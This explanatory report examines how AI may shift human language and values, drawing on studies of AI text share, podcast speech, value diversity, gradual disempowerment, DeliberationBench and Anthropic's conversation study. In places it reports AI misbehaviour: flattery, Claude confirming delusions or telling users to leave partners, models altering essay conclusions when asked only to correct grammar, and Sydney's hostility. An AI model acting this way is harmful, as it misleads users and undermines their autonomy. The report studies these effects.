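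By this method, 68% of biomedical abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. The second figure is the share of papers in which a model helped with some part, not the share of words it wrote. Among 255-word passages, the share ranged from 32% in methods sections to 68% in discussion sections. The results broadly agree with a publisher's survey in mid-2025, in which over 70% of respondents used language models to help write.

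| Text | Estimated AI share | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues | rests mostly on one detector, which is poor outside English |
| English web pages, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues | no correction for AI text that the detector missed |
| American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% | *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* | false alarms matter more when the share is low |
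| Reviews for AI conferences, 2023–24 | 6.5% to 16.9% of the text | Liang and colleagues | old, and depends on the sample AI reviews |
| Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues | assumes people's own word use followed its earlier trend |

The excess-word method is of limited help in studying values because it estimates AI's share by assuming that people would have kept writing as they did before. A researcher studying values wants to find out whether people changed, so she cannot assume this about the words she is studying. She could estimate AI's share from style words such as "delve" and use it to correct her count of "independence", but the estimate would be too high if people had started using such words more in their own writing. For example, if people had come to use "these" in 38% of the abstracts they wrote without AI, the estimated minimum AI share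 would fall from 25% to 19%.

Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish AI use from people borrowing AI's words, though they expect borrowing to be much smaller and slower. Holzwarth and colleagues add that some writers now avoid those words, which would make the estimate of AI use too low.

### Do people pick up AI's words in speech?

Speech offers a way to check whether people's own language has changed, because in conversation they choose the words themselves. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 papers from machine-learning conferences with 1,000 talks and found that words such as "significant" were becoming more common in both. But speakers often script such talks and may have used a chatbot to write the script.

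Because machines now write many texts, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied unscripted conversation. They collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly on science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. They tracked 20 words that language models overuse. These words became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while the frequency of 87 synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%.

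Changes in the use of individual words varied widely. Use of "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but use of "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, from roughly 30 uses to 50, but these were too few for the increase to be statistically significant.

Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI was the cause. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and may have caught on without AI, as "touch base" once did. "Align" may have risen because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. The makeup of the collection also changed, much as it did in Google Books. Each podcast supplied as many episodes after 2022 as before, but the episodes of one long interview show grew longer, and its share of all the words rose from 21% to 31%. If its guests speak more formally than those on other shows, that alone would raise the count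 of formal words.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended their study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), to 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026, that a program classed as spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. The use of this mix after the release estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT.

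Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than expected from its control (margin of error 22% to 63%). It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts but not in sports. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them by more than chance would explain.

Use of "delve" then fell sharply. By early 2026 it was 15% below its expected level in science and technology, and 35% below in a broad sample of podcasts. People had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their expected levels.

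To test whether ChatGPT had picked up words that were already spreading, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no comparable rise. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

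The experiment shows that people can borrow a chatbot's words without noticing, but it measured borrowing only within a single session. The podcasts show a change lasting a year or more, but only among English-speaking hosts and guests, who are not typical of the population. Yakura and colleagues also concede that ChatGPT may have affected the use of the control words. Together, the two results make it likely that AI changed how some people speak. Anyone correcting a written collection for machine-written text can therefore no longer assume that people's own use of the words that chatbots use unusually often still follows its earlier trend.

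### From words to values

Someone can start saying "delve" instead of "explore" without changing her priorities. Putting her career above her father's care would be a harder change, because it would alter her life and conflict with commitments she already has. The speech studies therefore show only that AI can change habits of speech outside the conversations where people picked them up. Yakura and colleagues raise the question of whether values can spread the same way, but do not test it.

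A rise in the use of a value word is not much better as evidence. People may say "independence" more often because of a referendum, because high rents keep them living with their parents, or because they are complaining that everyone is obsessed with it. Counts also don't show which goal a person would give up for another. To learn that, a researcher would need to find passages where two goals conflict, record which one the speaker puts first, and check that the results agree with the same people's answers to a values questionnaire.

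Style words, which have nothing to do with values, could help her separate borrowed vocabulary from changed priorities. Suppose language models use "independence" 80% more than people do, and style words that they overuse by the same amount have become 10% more common in speech. If "independence" has also risen by 10%, borrowing explains the whole increase. If it has risen by 25%, something else, possibly the referendum, must explain the rest.

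How often a person uses words common in AI writing is an unreliable measure of their exposure to AI. The use of "delve" has fallen, which suggests that the people who know AI writing best may be the most careful to avoid its vocabulary.

### Which remedies work?

Recordings of unscripted speech exclude most machine-written text but introduce other errors. Yakura and colleagues noticed an unnatural rise in "um" in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription software, so they transcribed all their podcasts with a single program. Their filter for conversation also removed most religious podcasts, which are largely monologues. They dropped the category from the main study, which therefore leaves out some of the speech in which people talk most directly about values.

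Researchers could also use essays handwritten under supervision. If pupils answered the same question in an exam hall every year, no chatbot could write for them, and researchers could compare the essays over decades. However, pupils write what they think examiners want, so the essays would partly record perceived norms.

Researchers can also verify authorship by recording people as they write. One collection that Visokay and colleagues used contains 353 English texts by recruited writers and records the share of words that a model produced. But discarding the AI-assisted texts would remove the people most exposed to AI, whose values are the most likely to have changed.

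Filtering a large collection with a detector has the same drawback and is less thorough. If AI wrote 30% of the text and the detector caught 73% of it, AI would still account for about 11% of what remained. The false rise in "independence" would shrink from 24% to 9%. The filter would probably also delete writing by people who had picked up an AI-like style, removing evidence of the influence the researcher is looking for.

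Archives saved before 2022 provide a reliable baseline, and researchers can use them to measure how often AI detectors wrongly flag human writing. The copies should have been made at the time, since someone may have later used AI to revise an old page. But these archives can't show what happened afterwards.

The remaining option is to correct for AI's share of the text. In the example, if that share is 30%, give or take five percentage points, people's own use of "independence" could be anywhere between 94 and 105 per million. If models actually used the word 160 times per million instead of 180, the corrected figure would be 109 instead of 100. The correction also requires AI's share of words, while most of the estimates are of its share of whole pages or papers. The correction works best where AI's share is small. On .edu and .gov sites, where it is about 6%, AI text would raise the count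 by less than 5% even without a correction, but official pages are weak evidence of what ordinary people value.

Even a perfect correction would treat AI-assisted text as if it expressed nobody's values. But a man who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to his newspaper may read it, agree with every word and sign it. In the experiments on slanted writing help, people's own opinions moved towards what the AI had suggested, so the letter may match his views because the draft changed them. Researchers can't tell from the text alone whether this happened. They could find out by asking the members of an existing panel each year to talk without notes for five minutes about a difficult choice, then comparing what they said with their questionnaire answers and their use of AI.

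## How would a loss of diversity in values be detected?

AI could make people's values more alike without moving the average. If most people in a country consult models whose answers reflect similar priorities, those who care much more or much less about tradition than most might drift towards the middle. To detect this, researchers have to measure how much people differ from one another.

### Why an average can miss it

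Suppose that AI pulls everyone a share s of the way towards some point c. A person who scored x now scores

x′ = x + s(c − x) = (1 − s)x + sc

If everyone moves a fraction s of the way toward a point c, the average moves by s times its distance from c, and the standard deviation (SD) shrinks to (1 − s) times its former size. If s is 5% and c is at the present average, the average stays where it is and the SD falls by 5%. If c is half an SD above the average, the average rises by only 0.025 SD, and the SD still falls by 5%.

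An influence that shifts everyone's values by the same amount changes the average but not the standard deviation. Measuring the spread can therefore help show how AI influences people. A chatbot's users should become more alike if its influence weakens as they approach the chatbot's position, but not if it influences everyone equally.

A small fall in the SD removes a large share of the rarest positions. When scores follow a bell curve, 4.6% of people are more than 2 SD from the average. If every score moves 5% closer to the average, 3.5% are beyond the original 2 SD cutoffs, a drop of more than a fifth. The share beyond the original 3 SD cutoffs falls by about 40%, from 0.27% to 0.16%. A survey of 1,500 people would include about four people that far from the average before the change and two or three after it, so it could not show the loss.

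### Four kinds of difference

| What may become more alike | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People within a country | SD of individual scores, or average distance from the typical value profile | whether people form camps |
| Countries | SD of national averages | differences within each country |
| Camps | distance between the camps, spread inside each, and relative size | rare positions within a camp |
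| Rare positions | share of people beyond a fixed point, or number of distinct positions | changes among the majority |

To measure how far a population has split into camps, *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm that sorts respondents into two clusters, so that people in the same cluster answer as similarly as possible. By this measure, a society is most polarised when the two clusters are far apart and equal in size, and the members of each give similar answers.

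These measures can disagree. In the invented example below, two societies answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | a quarter each give 5 and 5, 5 and 1, 1 and 5, 1 and 1 | half give 4 and 4, half give 2 and 2 |
| SD of each question | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation between the questions | 0 | 1 |
| Distance between clusters, as a share of the scale | 0.5 | 0.5 |
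| Average distance from the centre of one's own cluster | 0.25 | 0 |
| Distinct pairs of answers | 4 | 2 |

People in A who disagree on one question may well agree on the other, whereas B consists of two camps that disagree on both. Yet if A turned into B, the SD would halve, and a researcher who looked only at the SD would conclude that people had come to agree. The clustering method always finds two clusters, even in a society like A that has no real camps, so a change in the distance between the clusters is more informative than the distance itself.

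### How large a fall can a survey detect?

With roughly normal answers, the standard error of an SD, as a share of the SD, is about √(d/2n), where n is the sample size and d the design effect. For the difference between two surveys it is √(d/n), so the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √(d/n)

With 1,500 people in each survey and a design effect of 1.5, this is 0.089. The SD must therefore fall by about 9% before two ordinary surveys would reliably detect it. Detecting a 5% fall would take about 4,700 people in each. If AI pulled only half the population, and the pull was towards the average, the SD of the whole would fall by 2.5%, and each survey would need about 19,000. (The design effect for an SD can differ from the one for an average, so these figures are approximate.)

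AI's influence may still be easier to detect in the spread of values than in their average. The same two surveys can detect a 0.125 SD shift in the average. If the models' position is half an SD from the average, AI would have to pull everyone a quarter of the way there to shift the average detectably, but only 9% of the way to reduce the SD detectably. The average is the more sensitive measure only when the models' position is more than about 1.4 SD away.

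Surveying the same people again helps less in detecting a change in the spread of values than in detecting a change in the average. With a correlation of 0.7 between surveys, the smallest detectable fall in the SD drops from 9% to about 6%. Researchers have to compare the SDs of the two surveys. Checking whether the people with the most extreme scores have moved towards the average isn't enough, because they usually will through regression to the mean, even if the SD hasn't changed.

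Random error in the answers makes a loss of diversity look smaller than it is. If error accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores, a 5% fall in the standard deviation of people's true values appears as a 3.7% fall in the standard deviation of their scores.

Detecting a loss of diversity between countries depends on the number of countries surveyed as well as the number of people. Suppose that national averages have a standard deviation (SD) 0.4 times that of individuals, and that national events make the averages change by different amounts, with an SD of 0.1 on the same scale. If 1,500 people were surveyed in each of thirty countries before and after, the SD of the national averages would have to fall by about 14% for the loss to be detected.

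### False signs of convergence

The upper limit of a scale can make people's values look more alike than they are. Suppose that a quarter of respondents choose each of 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, and then everyone comes to care one point more. Those who were at 6 can't go higher, so the answers become 4, 5, 6 and 6. The standard deviation falls 26%, from 1.12 to 0.83, though people differ as much as before. Researchers should be suspicious of a fall in spread on a question whose average is approaching either end of the scale.

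Changes in who answers a survey can have a similar effect. If half of the people more than 2 SD from the average stopped taking part, the sample would shrink by only 2.3%, but its SD would fall by about 6%. This is a realistic risk when a survey changes its method, because people with unusual views may distrust surveys.

Answers that respondents take from a chatbot would reduce the measured diversity most if they were close to the average. If 5% of questionnaires contained the same answer, equal to the average, the standard deviation (SD) would fall by 2.5%. If that answer were 1 SD from the average, it would shift the average and leave the SD almost unchanged.

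### Were values already converging?

Across countries, values were mostly moving apart. The World Values Survey has asked 40 questions about values in all seven of its waves, and 406,185 people have answered in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. Between 1981 and 2022, national averages diverged on 27 of the 40. The SD of the averages rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience. (By the definitions used here, many of these questions measure attitudes.)

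An average across countries can conceal changes in how much their values differ, as Australia and Pakistan show. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. The average of the two countries hardly changed, but the gap between them grew from 7 points, with Australia higher, to 31 points, with Pakistan higher.

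Countries' values diverged mainly because rich Western countries became more tolerant of individual choice while opinion in most of Asia and Africa stayed about the same. But neighbouring countries became more alike. The overall pattern also appeared among the 18 countries surveyed at least five times, so changes in which countries took part do not seem to explain it.

On the questions where countries diverged most, the gaps grew most clearly over the first five waves and then levelled off. They levelled off before people used chatbots, so if the eighth wave finds that countries have stopped diverging, AI will not be needed to explain it. A clear fall in the differences between distant regions would be more surprising, particularly if countries moved towards the values expressed by the models they use.

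There was no general trend within countries. People's answers became more varied in some and more uniform in others. Countries whose people agreed most with one another also tended to differ most from the rest of the world, so diversity within countries can shrink while diversity between them grows.

Americans have split more clearly into two camps. Young and colleagues analysed ten American election surveys from 1988 to 2024, using 14 questions on social issues, economic policy and racial inequality. The distance between the two clusters of respondents rose from 0.22 to 0.36 of the scale. Nearly all of that rise came between 2008 and 2020, and the distance then fell slightly by 2024. The clusters' relative size and internal spread barely changed. In 76 countries with repeated surveys, the distance between clusters grew a little on average, but so did the disagreement within them, and the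 researchers found no clear worldwide increase in polarisation. AI cannot have caused the American rise, and one survey since ChatGPT's release is not enough to tell whether AI helped to halt it.

### More similar writing

Most evidence that AI reduces diversity comes from what people write with it. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot as they liked. About half of the 55 used it heavily. When a program compared the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, apart from those that people had written alone. Essays by people who used the chatbot only for information or advice were about as varied as the control group's.

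The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. More neutral essays would reduce the spread of expressed opinion even if the average position stayed the same. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 participants with the control group would avoid this problem, though including light users would dilute the effect.

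A second test removed that choice. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments on each, and had three models revise the essays. The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays in various directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and sometimes altered the conclusion even when told only to correct grammar.

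Models also produce fewer rare arguments when they write alone. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and AI essays in 195 debates from the *New York Times*. Of the main arguments people made, 65.3% appeared only once in their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Most of the models' arguments (77%) overlapped substantially with one that a human had made, so the models mainly repeated familiar positions. On two-sided questions, the models took a strong stance in 63.4% of essays, compared with 76.1% for people.

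Earlier experiments also found that AI made people's ideas more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews work by Doshi and Hauser, who found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other. It also cites a brainstorming experiment in which users' ideas converged as a group, although each person felt more productive. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in these studies a person stays in charge and AI assists. The results may differ where AI does most of the work and people contribute only at certain stages.

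### Does similar wording mean similar values?

Similar style is weak evidence of similar values. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made the writing more uniform without changing its core content.

Similarity of argument is better evidence, but it may still be a property of the text alone. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, collected comments from Indians and Americans on same-sex marriage and Islam, and had GPT-4 rewrite them to be constructive. The rewritten versions expressed conservation values less and universalism and benevolence more. Comments by opponents of same-sex marriage often became neutral or even supportive. (GPT-4 also labelled the values, so some of the measured change could reflect how it reads its own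 prose.)

When other people read both versions, those who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam found the human comments closer to their own values, while supporters preferred the rewritten ones. The opponents evidently still held the views that the rewriting had removed from the text. A researcher who studied only the comments would have mistaken a loss of diversity in what people appeared to say for a loss of diversity in their values.

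A loss of diversity in what people write could still affect values later. If conservative comments become rare online, readers may conclude that few people hold conservative views. In the experiments on slanted writing help, people's attitudes moved towards the suggestions, so someone who signs a neutral essay might also become more neutral. Similar texts alone don't show that either has happened. To test for these effects, researchers would need to ask writers privately for their priorities before and after, and compare how widely the answers vary.

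### A direct test on value profiles

Rahman and colleagues made such a comparison in their experiment, where a conversation with a chatbot briefly moved people towards personal values. They measured how far each participant's scores on the four higher-order groups of values were from the average of the others in the same condition. Just after the conversation, the three chatbot groups had not become detectably more alike than the people who read a fixed text, and the chatbot groups' written advice had not converged either. People had moved in a common direction but stayed about as far apart, as would happen if everyone's values shifted by the same amount.

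One task later, the shift in the average had almost disappeared, but the spread of value profiles had fallen by 8% to 22% in the chatbot groups and risen by 11.5% among the readers. The difference from the readers was statistically significant for the ChatGPT and Gemini groups and just short of significant for the Claude group.

Participants came to differ less in how strongly they preferred some values to others, but there was no detectable change in how much their rankings of the values differed. This contraction is therefore hard to interpret as convergence on the models' values. About half of the contrast also came from the readers becoming more varied, and with only 50 readers, chance may have played a part.

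The experiment could easily have missed a real convergence in rankings. Judging by the reported p-value, it could reliably detect only a relative fall of about a quarter or more, five times the 5% in the example above. Its result rules out a dramatic convergence after one conversation but provides little evidence about the effect of years of use.

### Could AI make people more different?

There is some reason to expect models to make people's values more alike. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' value profiles lie closer to one another than those of any human population they examined, and sit at the edge of the human range. They show this on a two-dimensional map of ten values, which can distort distances. If users' values moved towards the models' values, their average would shift and their spread would shrink.

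But a chatbot responds to the person using it. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, each model gave broadly similar replies to different people, yet participants' advice reflected their own conversations. Flattery could also push users' values further apart. If AI moved everyone's values 5% further from the average, the average would again stay the same, and the standard deviation would rise by 5%.

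Developers may increase this effect by adapting models to individuals. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an email tool that learns its user's preferences, partly to address the concern that AI makes writing uniform. Developers could also offer several assistants with different roles, which *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests may expose writers to a wider range of ideas than a single assistant would. But preserving someone's tone in an email does not necessarily preserve their values, and a chatbot that learns a user's values might exaggerate them.

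Both effects could occur at once and cancel out. If AI drew half the population 5% closer to the average and pushed the other half 5% further away, the population's SD would rise by only 0.1%. Surveys would show no change in the average or the spread, although AI had affected everyone. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign users to a chatbot that remembers them or one that does not. After several months, they would compare the spread of values in the two groups. Detecting a 10% difference in the SD would take about 780 people in each group.

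## Would a detected shift show disempowerment or legitimate influence?

If researchers found a shift in values and traced it to AI, they would still have to decide whether people had lost control over their culture or had changed their minds. They couldn't decide this from the size of the shift, because good advice could change people's values as much as manipulation could.

### The argument that culture could escape human control

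*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Its definition of culture includes beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and it treats these as variants that compete to spread. A recipe may spread because it feeds people, and a conspiracy theory because it exploits their fears, but both have so far needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do.

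AI could remove that limit. Printing presses and cameras helped people make and spread culture, whereas an AI system could write a story, choose who sees it and discuss it with the reader. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt such systems because they are cheap, personal and endlessly patient. Ideas that AI systems reproduce easily would then spread more easily than others, even if they didn't benefit people. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm in this case small.

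Each premise of the argument predicts something that researchers could look for.

| Premise | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Culture has served people fairly well because it depended on them | communities with very harmful practices shrink or give them up | mixed, since some harmful practices have lasted |
| AI can replace people in making, selecting and discussing culture | a growing AI share of what people read, of recommendations and of personal conversations | AI already writes a sizeable share of web pages |
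| Competition makes adoption hard to refuse | people who avoid AI lose audiences or social contact | little either way |
| AI favours ideas that it reproduces easily | such ideas spread although people neither like them nor benefit | Sydney, on a small scale |
| People lose the ability to steer culture | criticism, campaigns and schooling change it less than before | little either way |

None of these premises implies that average values will move in a particular direction, or at all. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which culture made for people flourishes but loses its influence. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and networks are thriving while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. People could keep their values but lose the means to shape the culture around them. Values can also change greatly while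 people remain in charge, as American views of same-sex relations did before chatbots existed.

The rise and fall of "delve" in podcasts suggests that people can still reject what AI spreads, but a priority picked up from AI would be harder to recognise than a word. Disempowerment scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress, as the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stalled, AI might replace people in only some cultural roles.

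### One rise in tolerance, three explanations

Suppose heavy chatbot users come to find it 0.1 SD more acceptable to move an elderly parent into a nursing home, while light users' views stay the same. The heavy users may have learned that good homes offer company and a nurse at night. Chatbots may have told tired sons and daughters what they wanted to hear. Or a company may have trained its model to put the user's own needs first. Each explanation would produce the same survey result, but other observations could help distinguish them.

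| Explanation | Who would move | What else would produce the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments | people on both sides of the question | the same facts from a nurse or a leaflet |
| Flattery | people who already approved would approve more, and opponents would become more opposed | any listener who always agreed |
| A developer's choice | mainly users of that company's model, after it changed | another model trained the same way |

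Flattery would leave the clearest trace. If 60% of users leaned towards approval and 40% against, and flattery moved everyone equally far in the direction they already leaned, each person would have to move 0.5 SD to raise the average by 0.1 SD (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5). That would considerably widen the spread of opinion. If the spread did not grow, flattery would be an unlikely explanation unless nearly everyone had already leaned the same way.

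Identifying the cause of a shift would not settle whether the influence was legitimate. Few people would object, for example, if a developer chose to make its model give accurate information about nursing homes.

### Proposed tests of legitimacy

One proposed test of legitimate influence is whether people changed their minds because they received reasons. A daughter who hears that her father would have more company in a care home can check whether this is true. But someone can still mislead her by giving her some accurate reasons and leaving out others. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, factually accurate historical summaries moved opinion in different directions depending on how the AI framed them. People also acquire many values without being given reasons. A boy may become generous by watching his grandmother, and hardly anyone would call her influence illegitimate.

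Another test is whether people knew that something was influencing them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that unconscious influence undermines autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Experiments have repeatedly found that people do not notice AI's effect on them, so many influenced participants would fail this test. But few people could say where they got their other values either, and knowing about an influence may not weaken it, as warnings about slanted writing assistance showed. A more workable version uses the paper's observation that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy for facts to persuade them but object to flattery, and researchers could ask them about this in advance.

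Under the endorsement test, a change in a person's values is legitimate if she approves of it on reflection. The test's weakness is that AI may have shaped the values she uses to judge the change. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls cultural disempowerment self-concealing for this reason. People notice when they lose a job, but they experience a change in culture as simply wanting different things. This is a serious objection to relying on endorsement alone. It also creates a problem for Sahoo's own position, because if approval can be a symptom of capture and complaints are also evidence of it, nothing people say could count as evidence against capture. Researchers would need evidence that does not depend on approval, such as whether people heard the opposing case.

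Better information does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that even well-informed preferences change, through drift, deliberate choice or a transformation of the person. Someone then has to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how hard it is to choose what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. A woman who now puts her career first might pity her younger self, who might have been horrified by the change. Asking her to reflect after several weeks without a chatbot, among people who disagree with her, would make her judgement more independent but could not recover the judgement she would have made without AI.

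Whether people can reverse a change is easier to observe. A deactivation trial lasting some months could show whether users' values return to where they were. Reversibility limits the damage from bad influence, but it does not show which influence is bad. Many good changes are permanent. Someone who has come to see a despised minority as equals, for example, may be unable to return to their old view and not want to. Influence that wears off in a week can still be manipulative. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) combines reversibility with other safeguards, including disclosure, reflective endorsement and the ability to contest the influence, and argues that these requirements should become stricter as a system gains more power over people's preferences. It adds that people's use of such a system does not show that they are better off.

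The last proposal looks at the whole society and asks whether people still hear from many independent sources. Counting sources can be misleading if they resemble one another. If n sources all lean in similar directions, with a correlation of ρ between any two, their average varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Six chatbots with a correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2 independent sources. Even truly independent sources can agree on something terrible. Societies with little or no contact with one another accepted slavery.

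### Comparing AI with structured deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, which many people already regard as legitimate, and so avoids having to define legitimate influence. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views on some proposals, read balanced briefing material, discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their views again. If talking to AI moves people's views in the same direction as this process does, Hewitt and colleagues consider that a first reason to think the AI's influence is acceptable.

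The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans one of twelve topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the others talked to it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade.

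About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for American political issues and 1.30 points for AI policy. These averages are of the size of each change, regardless of direction, so they include the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI. The association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association among people who talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so its averages were less precise. A significant result in one group but not the other also does not establish that the two groups differ.

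Deliberation in the original polls also brought people's answers closer together, but the AI conversations did not. In the polls, the standard deviation of answers fell by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, which was not significantly more than in the travel group, and the partisan gap stayed roughly the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery as a possible reason but did not test it.

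Matching averages are weak evidence of a similar process. For example, suppose half of a group starts at 3 and half at 7.

| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| After deliberation | 4 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| After talking to AI | 2.5 | 8 | 5.25 |

Both processes raise the average by the same amount, but deliberation brings the two halves together and AI drives them apart.

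The benchmark also assumes that deliberative polls change minds mainly through information, reflection and discussion, as Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They also assume that another random sample would have moved in much the same way, and they concede that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. Somebody has to choose the poll's experts and write its briefing material, and the ideal of deliberation itself comes from Western liberal democracy. A model might even inform people better than the poll did, in which case a mismatch would unfairly count against it. For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning.

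DeliberationBench measures attitudes to policies after a single conversation and does not yet measure values. Organisers of future deliberative polls could add a values questionnaire. If deliberation left people's ranking of family and career unchanged while months of chatbot use altered it, researchers would need to explain the difference.

### Delegated judgement in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in ordinary use of AI. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

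It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. One Claude model filtered out conversations that had little relevance, such as technical ones, and another rated the rest. The sample contained about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The mild and moderate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

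| Possible distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | the user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

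About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users nearly always requested Claude's moral verdicts, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong, and rarely disputed the answers. Claude sometimes called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

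Rates per conversation do not show how many people are affected. If everyone had 300 conversations a year and the severe value cases were spread evenly, about 13% of users would have at least one. If each affected person had ten such cases, the share would be 1.4%.

Users tended to like these conversations at the time. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably, but ratings were below average where users appeared to have acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers used expressions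 of regret to identify many of these cases, so low ratings are to be expected. They also did not ask the same users later whether they had changed their minds.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed.

The rates are also uncertain because severe cases are rare. If the rating model wrongly labelled one in 2,100 harmless conversations as a severe value case, false alarms would account for the entire reported rate. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the reported rates.

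Finding no confirmed distortion of value judgements is especially weak evidence that none occurred. The researchers saw one conversation at a time and could detect harm only if the user mentioned it there. A person whose values had really changed would not regret the advice, because it would fit their new values. The method is therefore least able to detect real changes in values, which are the changes that matter most when studying a population.

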